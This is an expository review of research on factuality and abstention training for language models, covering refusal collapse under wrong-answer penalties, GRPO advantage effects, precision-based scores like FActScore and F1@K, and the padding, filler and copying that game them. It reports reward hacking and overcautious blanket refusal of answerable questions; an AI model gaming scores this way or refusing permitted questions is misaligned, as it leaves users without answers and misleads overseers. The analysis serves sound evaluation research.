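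A model can also end up refusing every question even when the grading is accurate and the model knows many of the answers. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes training on the net score, with a penalty of $L$ for each wrong answer. Its main example uses $L = 4.5$, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model's chance of being right is above 82%.

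In the experiments, 80% of the questions were hard ones that the model got right 15% to 35% of the time, and 20% were easy ones that it got right at least 90% of the time. Taking 25% and 95% as typical values, answering a hard question earns −3.1 on average and answering an easy one earns +0.7. The best policy is to answer only the easy questions, which earns an average of about 0.15 per question over the whole mix, compared with −2.4 for answering everything.

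If the model had a separate adjustable number for each question that set how likely it was to answer, training would lower the number for hard questions and raise it for easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that such a model ends up close to the correct rule. But a language model uses the same parameters for every question, so a change that makes it decline a hard question also tends to make it decline an easy one. Because the losses on hard questions are much larger than the gains on easy ones, training moves the model toward declining questions in general.

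Developers usually guard against such drift with an extra penalty for moving away from the original model. It uses the KL divergence, a measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another, multiplied by a strength $\beta$. Let $v$ be the number that controls whether the model answers a question, with the probability of answering equal to $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-v})$, and let $v_0$ be its original value. If answering earns $m$ on average, training pushes $v$ by an amount proportional to

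$$\pi(1-\pi)\,\big[\,m - \beta(v - v_0)\,\big].$$

Inside the brackets, $m$ is the push from the reward and $\beta(v - v_0)$ is the pull back toward the original model. Both are multiplied by $\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 times, making both forces 2,500 times weaker. The reward signal fades because abstentions always earn 0, so only the rare answers provide information about whether answering earns more than abstaining. The pull back grows in proportion to the distance from $v_0$ as $v$ falls, but $\pi(1-\pi)$ shrinks exponentially.

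The penalty for drifting is also too small to rule out complete refusal. For a model that originally answered 88% of questions, as in the paper's simulations, never answering has a KL divergence of about 2.1. At $\beta = 0.05$, the top of the range the researchers consider typical, the penalty is about 0.1 points per question, while refusing avoids losing about two points in the example above. Measuring the divergence in the opposite direction would make the penalty for never answering infinite and keep the model answering some questions, but standard training doesn't measure it that way.

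Meanwhile the reward curve looks encouraging, because it rises steadily and levels off near zero, not far from the best possible 0.15. The average reward is the share of questions answered times the average result of an answer. If the model cut back equally on easy and hard questions, its reward would rise from −2.4 when it answers everything to −0.24 when it answers 10% and −0.02 when it answers 1%. Che and colleagues prove that, under conditions a developer can check from training logs, the curve approaches zero roughly as one over the training time. A plot of coverage would immediately show that the model is answering fewer and fewer questions.

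The model can eventually recover. Easy questions still push it very weakly toward answering, and it slowly learns to separate them from the hard ones. Once most of its few remaining answers are to easy questions, the average reward for answering rises back above the reward for abstaining, and the answer rate climbs. The theory predicts that recovery time grows exponentially with the amount of separation the model needs.

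### When the comparison group cancels the penalty

GRPO adds a second problem, because dividing by the standard deviation can remove the penalty from the calculation. Suppose the algorithm samples $G$ responses to a question, and answers have become so rare that a group contains at most one. The other responses are abstentions and earn 0. If the single answer is right, the mean reward is $1/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{G-1}/G$, which gives the answer an advantage of

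$$\frac{1 - 1/G}{\sqrt{G-1}/G} = \sqrt{G-1}.$$

If the answer is wrong, its reward, the mean and the standard deviation are all proportional to $L$. The advantage, which is the reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, is therefore $-\sqrt{G-1}$ and does not depend on $L$. A wrong answer counts exactly as much as a right one, whatever penalty the developer chose. The expected advantage of answering is $(2q-1)\sqrt{G-1}$, which is positive whenever $q$ is above one half.

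At a penalty of 4.5, the threshold for answering therefore drops from 82% to 50%. Answering a question that the model has a 70% chance of getting right loses 0.65 points on average under the designed reward, yet training pushes the model to give such risky answers, which the penalty was supposed to discourage.

The substitution happens only when the answer rate is well below $1/G$. At higher rates a group contains several answers, so the size of the penalty matters again, and training makes the model answer questions in the 50% to 82% range less often. The two effects balance at an answer rate on the order of $1/G$. The number of responses per group, $G$, therefore affects how often the model answers these questions, though nobody chose it for that purpose.

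Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation preserves the penalty but doesn't prevent the drift toward refusal. Some training systems discard groups in which every response abstains and sample new ones, but this doesn't prevent the drift either. With groups of eight and an answer rate of one in a thousand, more than 99% of groups consist entirely of abstentions. Replacing them makes each training step more effective, but it requires so many more samples that the reward's effect on the model per sample is unchanged.

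### Questions the models could still answer

Che and colleagues tested the drift on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, using trivia questions in the mix of hard and easy described above. Their training method does not divide by the standard deviation, so the second problem could not have caused the outcome. The model had to begin each response with one symbol for answering or another for refusing, so the researchers could read its probability of answering directly.

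In all three runs, the model's median probability of answering on 500 easy questions kept out of training fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model still got 94% to 97% of these questions right, so it had stopped answering without losing the knowledge. By the end of training, at 8,000 steps, the median probability of answering was below 0.00002.

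The most convincing evidence is a control that removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else. The median for the easy questions stayed at 1.000 throughout, so the losses on hard questions must have caused the collapsed models to stop answering easy ones. At the end of training, the strength of the reward signal was zero in the collapsed models and 108 in the control.

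In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps, but it later partly recovered. The model was cautious from the start, answering only 51% of the questions it could answer when it had the option to refuse. After the collapse, its answer rate on easy questions stayed near one in 10,000 for roughly 6,000 steps, then rose at some point between steps 6,310 and 7,943. The median probability of answering returned to 1.0, but the mean reached only 0.65, so the model still refused a sizable minority of easy questions. One run is not enough to tell how typical this recovery is.

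### Why some penalized models keep answering

These experiments show that collapse can happen, but the researchers built their question mix so that answering everything would lose. They argue that TruthRL avoided collapse because its data may not have met that condition, and because its penalty was already 1, so GRPO did not change it.

TruthRL's results support this only in part. Answering nearly everything had a positive score (+20.8) when the model could read retrieved documents, but a negative one when it couldn't. Without documents, a Qwen model trained on the right-or-wrong reward got 35.3% of the CRAG questions right and 64.5% wrong. The version trained on the three-valued reward still answered about a third of the questions, getting 24.9% of all questions right and 8.7% wrong. If the training questions resembled the test questions, answering everything had a negative average reward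 during training, yet the model still learned to choose which questions to answer.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, also found a large drop in coverage without a complete collapse. They trained Qwen3-14B with penalties that set the bar for answering between 60% and 90%, and did not divide by the standard deviation. Over 12 fairly short runs, the share of TriviaQA questions the model answered fell from 79% to between 28% and 46%, depending on the variant. Much of that drop was appropriate, since only 57% of the original model's answers were right. But in every variant the average score ended within 0.03 points of zero, the score a model would get by refusing every question.

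Their runs also tested whether training can teach a model to follow a stated threshold. In one variant the penalty matched the threshold in the prompt, and in another it stayed the same regardless of the prompt. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced coverage by about two percentage points in both, so matching the penalty to the threshold added no visible control. Terven and colleagues point to one obstacle with their reward, which subtracts a fixed amount for each answer. If every sampled response to a question is an answer, a larger deduction lowers all the rewards equally, and the comparison within the group cancels it.

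The theory is also limited because its proofs cover simplified models, not ordinary language models, which use the same parameters to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer. For ordinary models, the evidence comes only from the experiments, which used one family of models, short factual questions and a forced choice between two opening symbols. Nobody has shown that a model that declines in its own words collapses in the same way. TruthRL's models declined in ordinary text, which may be one reason they kept answering.

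### Deciding whether to answer after training

As a fix, Che and colleagues propose removing the model's option to abstain during training. The model answers every question, so its answer rate cannot fall to zero, and it reports a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1 with each answer. After training, a separate rule shows the answer only if $c$ is above the threshold.

Let $Y$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

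$$\alpha Y + 1 - (Y - c)^2.$$

The squared term, known as the Brier score, makes the expected reward highest when $c$ equals the true chance $q$ of being right. The weight $\alpha$ on correctness has to be greater than 1 so that becoming more accurate always raises the expected reward. A model that reports $c = q$ earns $\alpha q + 1 - q(1-q)$ on average. With $\alpha = 0$, a model that is right 30% of the time would earn 0.79, while one that is always wrong and reports $c = 0$ would earn 1. Training could then raise the reward by making the model worse at hard questions.

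With $\alpha = 2$ and the same mix of questions, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered about 80% of the easy questions at the 82% bar, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. In a single run, the larger model reached 98% coverage and 94% accuracy. In these tests, the confidence came from a small added component that reads the model's internal state. It is unknown whether the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

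Terven and colleagues separated answering from abstaining more completely. They left the answering model unchanged and trained another copy on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own judgment, this selector raised coverage on TriviaQA from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, it beat the same filter but scored slightly below a system that refuses every question. Keeping abstention out of training prevents the collapse, but the system still needs a confidence estimate that is reliable on unfamiliar questions.

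### Higher scores from fewer attempts

Training can also raise a published score without giving users more right answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards a right answer with 2, a refusal with 1 and a wrong answer with −1, and adds smaller terms for the format and for the facts in the model's reasoning. Ignoring those terms, an answer with probability $q$ of being right earns $3q - 1$ on average, so refusing earns more when $q$ is below two thirds.

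They tested the method on 300 SimpleQA questions and reported the refusal rate and the accuracy on attempted questions. For a 7-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, that accuracy rose from 2.09% to 2.81%. The percentages imply that the model gave five right answers both before and after training. Refusals doubled from 61 to 122, which removed 61 wrong answers from the denominator. Giving fewer wrong answers is still useful. In the second model they trained, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 2.97% to 3.21% even though right answers fell from seven to six.

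*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in the trained model the KnowRL team released. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its accuracy on attempted questions was 5.71%, compared with 2.00% for the original model. But it refused 93.0% of the questions, up from 10.2%, which left 35 attempts, and it got only two right, down from nine.

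They also repeated KnowRL's training, which starts with a supervised stage where the model imitates example responses before reinforcement learning. Without that stage, refusals rose from 7% in the first fifth of training to 97% in the last. The model collapsed into refusing in the same way when they kept the supervised stage but used the learning rate in the released code, which is ten times the one in the paper and makes each training step change the model more. With the supervised stage and the paper's settings, refusals stayed around 0.2%.

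This collapse probably has a simpler cause than the one Che and colleagues describe. The reward favors refusing any question that the model has less than a two-thirds chance of answering correctly, and these models' chances are rarely close to that. The stable run ended with an average reward of about −0.64, while refusing everything would have earned at least 0. That run seems to have stayed stable because the model never learned to refuse more often, which would have raised its reward. In an early version of the first stage, refusals had already dropped from 22.7% to 3.7% on a sample of questions, so there may have been too few for reinforcement learning to strengthen.

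Amatya and colleagues compared five methods by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each one and asking every version the same 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The table gives counts calculated from their percentages, with the two rates in the last columns.

| Training method | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right among attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% | 5.7% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% | 5.6% |
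| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% | 5.4% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% | 5.4% |
| FactGRPO | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% | 6.6% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

FLAME, which trains a model to prefer its more accurate responses, has the highest accuracy on attempted questions, 21.5% compared with 18.1% for the untrained model, but its overall accuracy fell from 3.4% to 3.2%. The higher rate comes entirely from declining 39 more questions. This spared users 37 wrong answers but doesn't show that the model knows more. KnowRL barely changed this model. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once and with less computation than the original teams used, so small differences in the table mean little.

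FactGRPO, designed for long answers, has the highest F-score because it guessed more often. It attempted 398 more questions than the untrained model and got 18 more right, a success rate of 4.5% on the extra attempts. That rate is terrible for a user, but extra guesses raise the F-score if their success rate is above half the current F-score, and half the untrained model's F-score is 2.9%. FAITH attempted all 1,000 questions, but only 1.8% of its extra attempts succeeded, so its F-score fell.

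## Long answers scored by the share of true claims

On a test of short questions, a model can shrink the denominator only by leaving questions blank. It has much more control over the denominator when the score is the share of true claims in a long answer, since a biography might contain five claims or fifty. It can raise its score by leaving out the claims it is least sure of, or by adding claims that are almost certain to be true.

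### Breaking a biography into claims

The usual way of scoring long answers comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which tested three systems on writing biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages. Annotators split each biography into statements with one piece of information each, then marked each statement as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant to the request. A biography's score is the share of its statements that Wikipedia supports, and a system's FActScore is the average over the biographies it didn't decline to write. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before answering, 71.5%.

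Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic version in which language models split the text into statements and check them. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a later scorer of this kind extracts 23 claims from a typical answer of 14 sentences. It runs a model on each sentence to find the claims, then does a web search and another model call for each claim. The whole process takes about 100 seconds.

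A system can raise its FActScore by declining requests, because declined requests are left out of the average. ChatGPT declined 14.2% of requests, and counting those as zeros would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%. Declining requests about obscure people helps the score most, since ChatGPT scored 80% on the best-known people and 16% on the least known. Cutting a biography short would also usually raise the score, because all three systems made more errors toward the end. Min and colleagues acknowledged that declining often or writing fewer facts can raise a FActScore, and recommended publishing the abstention rate and the average number of facts alongside it.

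Models with the same share of true claims can differ a lot in how many true and false claims they make. Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from early 2023, both scored about 40%, but Alpaca averaged 17 claims per biography and Vicuna 46. A typical Vicuna biography therefore had about 18 true claims and 27 false ones, compared with 7 true and 10 false for Alpaca. Some readers would prefer Vicuna's biographies and others Alpaca's.

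The human and automatic versions also differ in how they treat irrelevant facts. The annotators' labels for ChatGPT were 50.0% supported, 27.5% unsupported and 8.3% irrelevant, with abstentions making up the rest. Dividing 50.0 by the sum of those three percentages gives the published score of 58.3%, so irrelevant facts lowered the score. The automatic checker checks only whether the source supports a fact, so a true statement about something else can count as a success.

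### A target for the number of claims

The share of claims that are true is the answer's precision. A natural partner is recall, the share of the facts that belong in the answer that it actually contains. But nobody has a complete list of the facts that belong in a biography. SAFE, a 2024 method that checks claims against Google searches, gets around this by choosing a target number $K$ of true claims. If an answer makes $T$ claims and the evidence supports $S$ of them, then

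$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R_K = \min\left(1, \frac{S}{K}\right),$$

and the score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two. Substituting $S$, $T$ and $K$ gives

$$F_1@K = \begin{cases} \dfrac{2S}{T+K} & \text{if } S \le K,\\[2ex] \dfrac{2S}{T+S} & \text{if } S \ge K.\end{cases}$$

Below the target, this score is the F-score used for short questions, with $K$ replacing the number of questions on the test and claims replacing attempted answers. The table shows five possible answers with $K$ set to 20.

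| Answer | Precision | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 claim, true | 100% | 10% |
| 10 claims, all true | 100% | 67% |
| 40 claims, 20 true | 50% | 67% |
| 20 claims, all true | 100% | 100% |
| 50 claims, all true | 100% | 100% |

F1@K fixes the most obvious fault of precision, which gives one safe claim the same score as fifty true ones. But when K is 20, it gives ten true claims with no errors the same score as twenty true claims mixed with twenty false ones, and many readers would not consider those answers equally good.

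The incentive to guess also changes when the number of true claims reaches the target. Below the target, as with short questions, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being true is above half the current score, which here is $S/(T+K)$. At or above the target, recall can't rise, so a new claim helps only if its chance of being true is above roughly the current precision. For example, if an answer has 28 claims, 12 of them true, and the target is 20, the threshold is 25%. Adding a claim with a 30% chance of being true would raise the answer's expected F1@K but lower its expected precision from 43%.

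*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) kept F1@K but changed how the scorer finds claims. It excludes advice, opinions and other unverifiable text. It also drops SAFE's relevance check, partly because that check threw out claims worth verifying. For each kind of request, $K$ is the median number of claims in the answers of all 16 models tested. These medians ranged from 11 for ordinary chat requests to 32 for detailed questions about a topic.

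Song and colleagues warn that F1@K favours longer answers. A newer version of GPT-3.5 averaged 8.6 sentences per answer and scored 43.5, while an older version averaged 16 and scored 56.0. They attribute the newer version's low score to its shorter answers. They also doubt that longer is always better, since a model that answers briefly and to the point scores lower if the other models in the comparison give rambling answers.

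$K$ therefore acts as a fixed denominator only while the list of models stays the same. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies from an untrained Llama model using values of $K$ taken from different groups of models. The score was 0.442 when $K$ was 5 and 0.331 when it was 29. The definition of $K$ also varies between papers. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which uses VeriScore as its main metric, sets $K$ to the median number of supported claims instead of all claims, which makes full recall easier to reach.

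### Padding with safe facts

F1@K discourages very short answers but rewards padding more than precision alone does, because a safe claim raises both precision and recall. Adding ten truisms to the table's answer with ten true claims would raise its F1@K from 67% to 100%. In an example from *Core* (2024), a biography of Joe Biden gets a perfect precision score by repeating "Biden is a human." ten times.

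Ramnath, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring Self-Rationalizers with Multi-Reward Distillation*, saw something similar in training. They rewarded a small model for explanations that a larger model judged factually correct. Asked whether a snow leopard can swim, the trained model wrote "The snow leopard is a cat." twice. When they added a reward for varied wording, the model began producing incomplete explanations instead.

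Sometimes the scorer itself inflates the number of claims by splitting one statement into several. Song and colleagues found that SAFE turned a single description of Longwood House into four overlapping claims, starting with the claim that it is a place. If the description is true, the answer gets credit for it four times.

One remedy, proposed in *Core*, is to count only claims that are informative and don't repeat each other. Another is to give important claims more weight. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) tests this on answers with the key information removed or made wrong. For questions with a single answer, making the key information wrong lowered weighted precision from 72.8% to 48.7%. Leaving it out hardly affected precision, since missing claims aren't in the denominator, but lowered weighted recall from 52.4% to 27.5%. Weighting makes the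 score more sensitive to the information people need, as long as the scorer can tell which claims are important.

### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026; first appeared in 2025) describes the most complete attempt to train on claim counts. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds, which made it fast enough to use as a reward, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with it.

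They point out that a model can produce one correct fact much more easily than fifty correct facts with no errors, though both answers have perfect precision. In a preliminary training stage, they sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model to imitate the most precise one. Averaged over six tests, precision rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number of supported claims per answer fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

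*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem in other training runs, where models avoided errors by giving answers that were too short or uninformative. The researchers tried adding a reward for answers that an AI judge found more informative than the original model's, regardless of accuracy. They suspect that the judge preferred the trained model's short answers anyway, because the original model's long answers contained so many false claims.

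More directly rewarding the number of true claims can create a different problem, which is that the model adds true claims that don't answer the question. In one of Chen and colleagues' early experiments, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by saying that he is an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was detailed and precise but contained almost nothing about Wildes.

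Their final reward therefore has three parts. With $S$ supported claims out of $T$, it is

$$\frac{S}{T+1} + a\log(1+S) + bJ,$$

where $J$ is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The first term is precision with 1 added to the denominator, which avoids division by zero. It also slightly favours longer answers, as Amatya and colleagues note, since one true claim on its own earns 0.5 and fifty earn 0.98. The second term rewards detail, with each extra claim adding less than the one before, and the third rewards relevance and general quality.

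The table shows Chen and colleagues' results with different weights. Claim figures are averages per answer over the six tests. The win rate is how often GPT-4o, as judge, chose the trained model's answer over the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
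| Precision and detail ($a=0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($b=0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($a=0.01$, $b=0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three ($a=0.1$, $b=0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model in the third row has the highest precision, almost 15 more supported claims than the original model, and fewer than half as many unsupported ones. But the judge preferred its answers only 36.9% of the time. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had filled them with general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

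The precision-only model made more true claims than the original in this experiment and didn't shorten its answers. Its win rate of 43.5% suggests that some of those claims were off topic. One reason is that the precision term itself rewards adding safe facts. If 30 of an answer's 40 claims are true, adding one more true claim raises the precision term by 0.0064 but the detail term by only 0.0003 when $a$ is 0.01. The precision term therefore rewards a safe fact about twenty times as much as the term meant to encourage detail. With a detail reward this small, part of the difference between the second and third rows may be chance.

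The relevance judge raised the win rate to 54.4%, and Chen and colleagues chose that version as their main model even though it has no separate reward for detail. The judge discourages padding, but padding can still raise the reward. Losing the comparison lowers the reward by 0.1, and the same answer with 30 true claims out of 40 could offset that by adding 25 claims that are sure to be true. With $a$ at 0.1, 14 would be enough. This fits the last row, where the larger detail reward gave the most supported claims but lowered the win rate to 45.7%.

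The win rates come from an AI judge, and such judges can favour long answers. This bias probably isn't the main explanation here, since the two versions with the most supported claims had win rates below 50%. But Chen and colleagues did no human evaluation, so they can't say whether people would agree with the judge. They also reported the number of supported claims instead of VeriScore's recall, calling $K$ a semi-arbitrary constant. This total is easy to interpret next to precision, but it still counts the facts about immigration law.

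### The same answers under different scores

Amatya and colleagues, who compared five training methods on short questions, also tested those methods on long answers. They call Chen and colleagues' method FactGRPO. The table shows the results on 490 biographies. The last two columns count only claims that a language model judged both supported and relevant to the request.

| Training method | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Relevant precision | Relevant F1@20 |
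|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

FAITH has the highest precision and by far the lowest F1@K. Its first training stage uses short answers to factual questions as examples, and afterwards the average biography was three words long, down from 274. These answers would be almost useless to someone who asked for a biography.

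On a second set of requests, called Alpaca-Fact, most of FAITH's answers contained no verifiable claims. Their precision is zero divided by zero, so the scorer needs a rule for them. Amatya and colleagues count them as zero, which gives FAITH an average precision of 0.101, the lowest of any model. Leaving them out raises the average to 0.781, above the other models' range of 0.582 to 0.624. The two averages imply that only about one answer in eight contained a verifiable claim. FActScore similarly leaves out the biographies a system declines to write, so a method like FAITH could score very well on it.

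FactGRPO has the highest F1@K, but the evidence that it improved anything is weak. After the relevance filter, its 1.7-point gain over the untrained model was the only statistically significant one apart from FAITH's gain in precision. However, adding this one FactGRPO run to the group of models that determines $K$ would raise the target $K$ from 20 to 23, and FactGRPO's gain would no longer be significant.

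Amatya and colleagues also ran a much smaller experiment than the original. They trained for 400 steps instead of roughly 3,700, and they trained a small add-on instead of changing all of the model's parameters. In their test of the original method, the number of supported claims fell, and precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca-Fact, compared with about 20 on each in Chen and colleagues' results. The reward barely rose during training. Because the experiment was so much smaller, the full method may still work as its inventors report.

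Amatya and colleagues also counted filler, meaning claims that are true but don't address the request. They found filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and describe it as reward hacking. For example, when the model had no information about a garden designer named Diego Suarez, it wrote that and then explained what garden designers do. The answer scored 0.93 for precision and 0 for relevance. It came from a run trained without the relevance term, but the term would have lowered its reward by only 0.1.

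Filler clearly raises the reward, but FactGRPO's 36% doesn't show that training caused the filler. Among the models that answered at length, 36% to 46% of biographies contained filler, so FactGRPO was at the low end. The relevance filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims from each FactGRPO biography and 1.4 from each of the untrained model's. The falling win rates reported by Chen and colleagues are better evidence that training on these rewards can make answers less relevant.

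For the models that wrote long answers, the relevance filter lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact. On Alpaca-Fact, FactGRPO scored slightly higher than the untrained model before filtering (62.4% against 61.8%) but lower afterwards (47.1% against 49.1%). These drops are overstated because the filter also removes relevant claims. Two of the researchers checked 300 claims. Among the claims they agreed on, 99% of those the filter kept were relevant, but only 55% of those it removed were irrelevant.

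The choice of evidence mattered even more. A true claim counts as unsupported if the search finds nothing to support it. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 35.1% to 14.0%. FactGRPO and FLAME scored slightly below the untrained model with web search but above it with Wikipedia. Differences of a point or two between training methods therefore mean little unless they also appear with other evidence and another value of $K$.

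### Copying the source

Search engines and assistants often have a model write an answer from several document passages. Developers can score the answer by the share of its sentences that the passages support. Copying from the passages is then a very safe way to pad the answer. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) counts a sentence as copied if at least half of its words are in verbatim matches of five or more words with the passages. In one collection of answers with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences were unsupported, compared with 12.2% of the sentences that models wrote themselves.

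If a share $\rho$ of the sentences is copied, and the passages support a share $s_c$ of the copied sentences and $s_a$ of the rest, the score is

$$s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a).$$

With the human-labelled rates, an answer with no copying would score 87.8% on average. Copying 40% of the sentences would raise that to 91.9%, and copying all of them to 98.1%, even though the model would be no better at writing accurate sentences.

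Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on this score with GRPO, which compares several answers to the same question. On the ASQA question set, the share of supported sentences rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of copied text also rose, from 38.8% to 72.8%, and the average answer shrank from 74 words to 14. A measure of how often the responses included the expected short answers fell from 45.5% to 27.6%.

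Subtracting a penalty for copying reduced copying on ASQA to 11.8%, but the model then refused to answer 64.5% of the questions. The average share of supported sentences was still 92.0%, so the checker must have counted most of the refusals as supported. A penalty for moving away from the original model kept copying at about its old level, but refusals rose from 6.1% to 14.7% and the answers became shorter and less informative.

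Their alternative, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence separately. A sentence gets no credit if the model copied it or if the checker would accept it on the basis of the question alone. Pham and colleagues call the second kind vacuous, and an example is "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song. Any other sentence gets credit based on $p$, the checker's estimate of the probability that the passages support it. The credit is zero up to $p = 0.5$ and then rises to 1 at $p = 1$. At $p = 0.75$ it is about 0.58.

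The second change is that ASC gives each sentence its own advantage, by comparing its credit with that of all the sentences in the eight sampled answers. A sentence with no credit gets the lowest advantage in the group, whatever answer it belongs to. Ordinary GRPO gives every sentence in an answer the same advantage, so a copied sentence becomes more likely if the answer scores well. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have strengthened 72.0% of the copied sentences it affected, nearly the same share as for supported sentences that the models wrote themselves (75.5%). Because the sentences in an answer no longer share a score under ASC, dropping a weak one also doesn't raise the score of the rest.

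The table gives each method's results on Qwen3.5-9B, averaged over five sets of questions. "Own sentences" are those the model didn't copy. Like ASC, the sentence reward scores each sentence separately, but it doesn't test for copied or vacuous sentences.

| Training | Own sentences unsupported | Own supported sentences per answer | Copied text | Vacuous sentences | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
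| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28% | 28% | 4.9% |
| GRPO, staying near the original | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27% | 32% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6% | 82% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 31% | 26% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22% | 13% | 0.2% |

The copy penalty has by far the lowest error rate, but only because the model refused four out of five questions. This is denominator shrinking again, and it is easy to spot from the number of supported sentences per answer. ASC lowered the error rate and raised the number of supported sentences. Across four models and five question sets, the median error rate for the models' own sentences fell by 38%, and the number of supported ones rose by 46%.

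Both parts of the test for credit seem to matter. Without the copy test, the share of copied text on Qwen3.5-9B rose to 33%, above the original 28%. Without the test for vacuous sentences, the share of vacuous sentences rose from 13% to 19%, and the error rate on one of Pham and colleagues' held-out sets doubled from 3.7% to 7.5%.

The evaluation used human annotators as well as automatic checkers. On one set of questions, the annotators found 24.8% of ASC's sentences unsupported, compared with 33.2% for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B. In 75 comparisons of whole answers, people preferred ASC's answer 22 times and the untrained model's 12 times, with no preference in the rest. Two AI judges rated the two sets of answers about equally. So ASC made the answers more reliable without making them worse, but there is only modest evidence that readers found them better overall.

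The copy test looks only for matching words, so a close paraphrase of a passage counts as the model's own sentence. Pham and colleagues found fewer near-copies than before in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, so the models don't seem to have exploited this yet. Copying is also sometimes useful, and someone who wants exact quotations from a contract would do better with the ordinary reward. A more serious problem is that ASC never rewards a refusal. The trained models refused less often even when the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases the AI judge preferred the original model's refusal.

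## Refusal rates and harmlessness rates

Refusing usually lowers a model's score when someone asks for a fact or a biography, but it is often the right response to a request for help with a crime, and developers run separate tests for it. They report the results mainly as three rates. The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The harmlessness rate is the share of responses that a grader, usually another model, judges harmless. The attack success rate is the share of attempts to obtain harmful output that succeed, so lower is better.

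The evaluators choose the requests in advance, so the denominator is fixed and the model can't improve its score by leaving some out. It can still get a perfect score by refusing everything, which gives it a refusal rate of 100%, a harmlessness rate of 100% and an attack success rate of 0%. Its only mistake is refusing harmless requests, which doesn't worsen any of the three rates.

A model that printed nothing would get the best possible score under the rule in *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (Pang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), which counts an empty response as a safe refusal when measuring attack success. *OPIUM* (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack success rate as one minus the refusal rate. Both choices are reasonable for models that write normal text.

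### Evasive assistants

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on people's choices between pairs of responses, and the resulting assistant often became evasive when a question was sensitive. *Constitutional AI*, another Anthropic paper from that year, says this happened because raters had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests. It also notes that an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know" would be harmless but useless.

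Researchers then built tests for over-refusal, which means declining a harmless request. XSTest (2023) has 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). OR-Bench (2024), a much larger test of the same kind, found that models that rejected more harmful prompts also tended to reject more harmless ones. Some of their apparent safety therefore probably came from a greater readiness to refuse anything that sounded dangerous.

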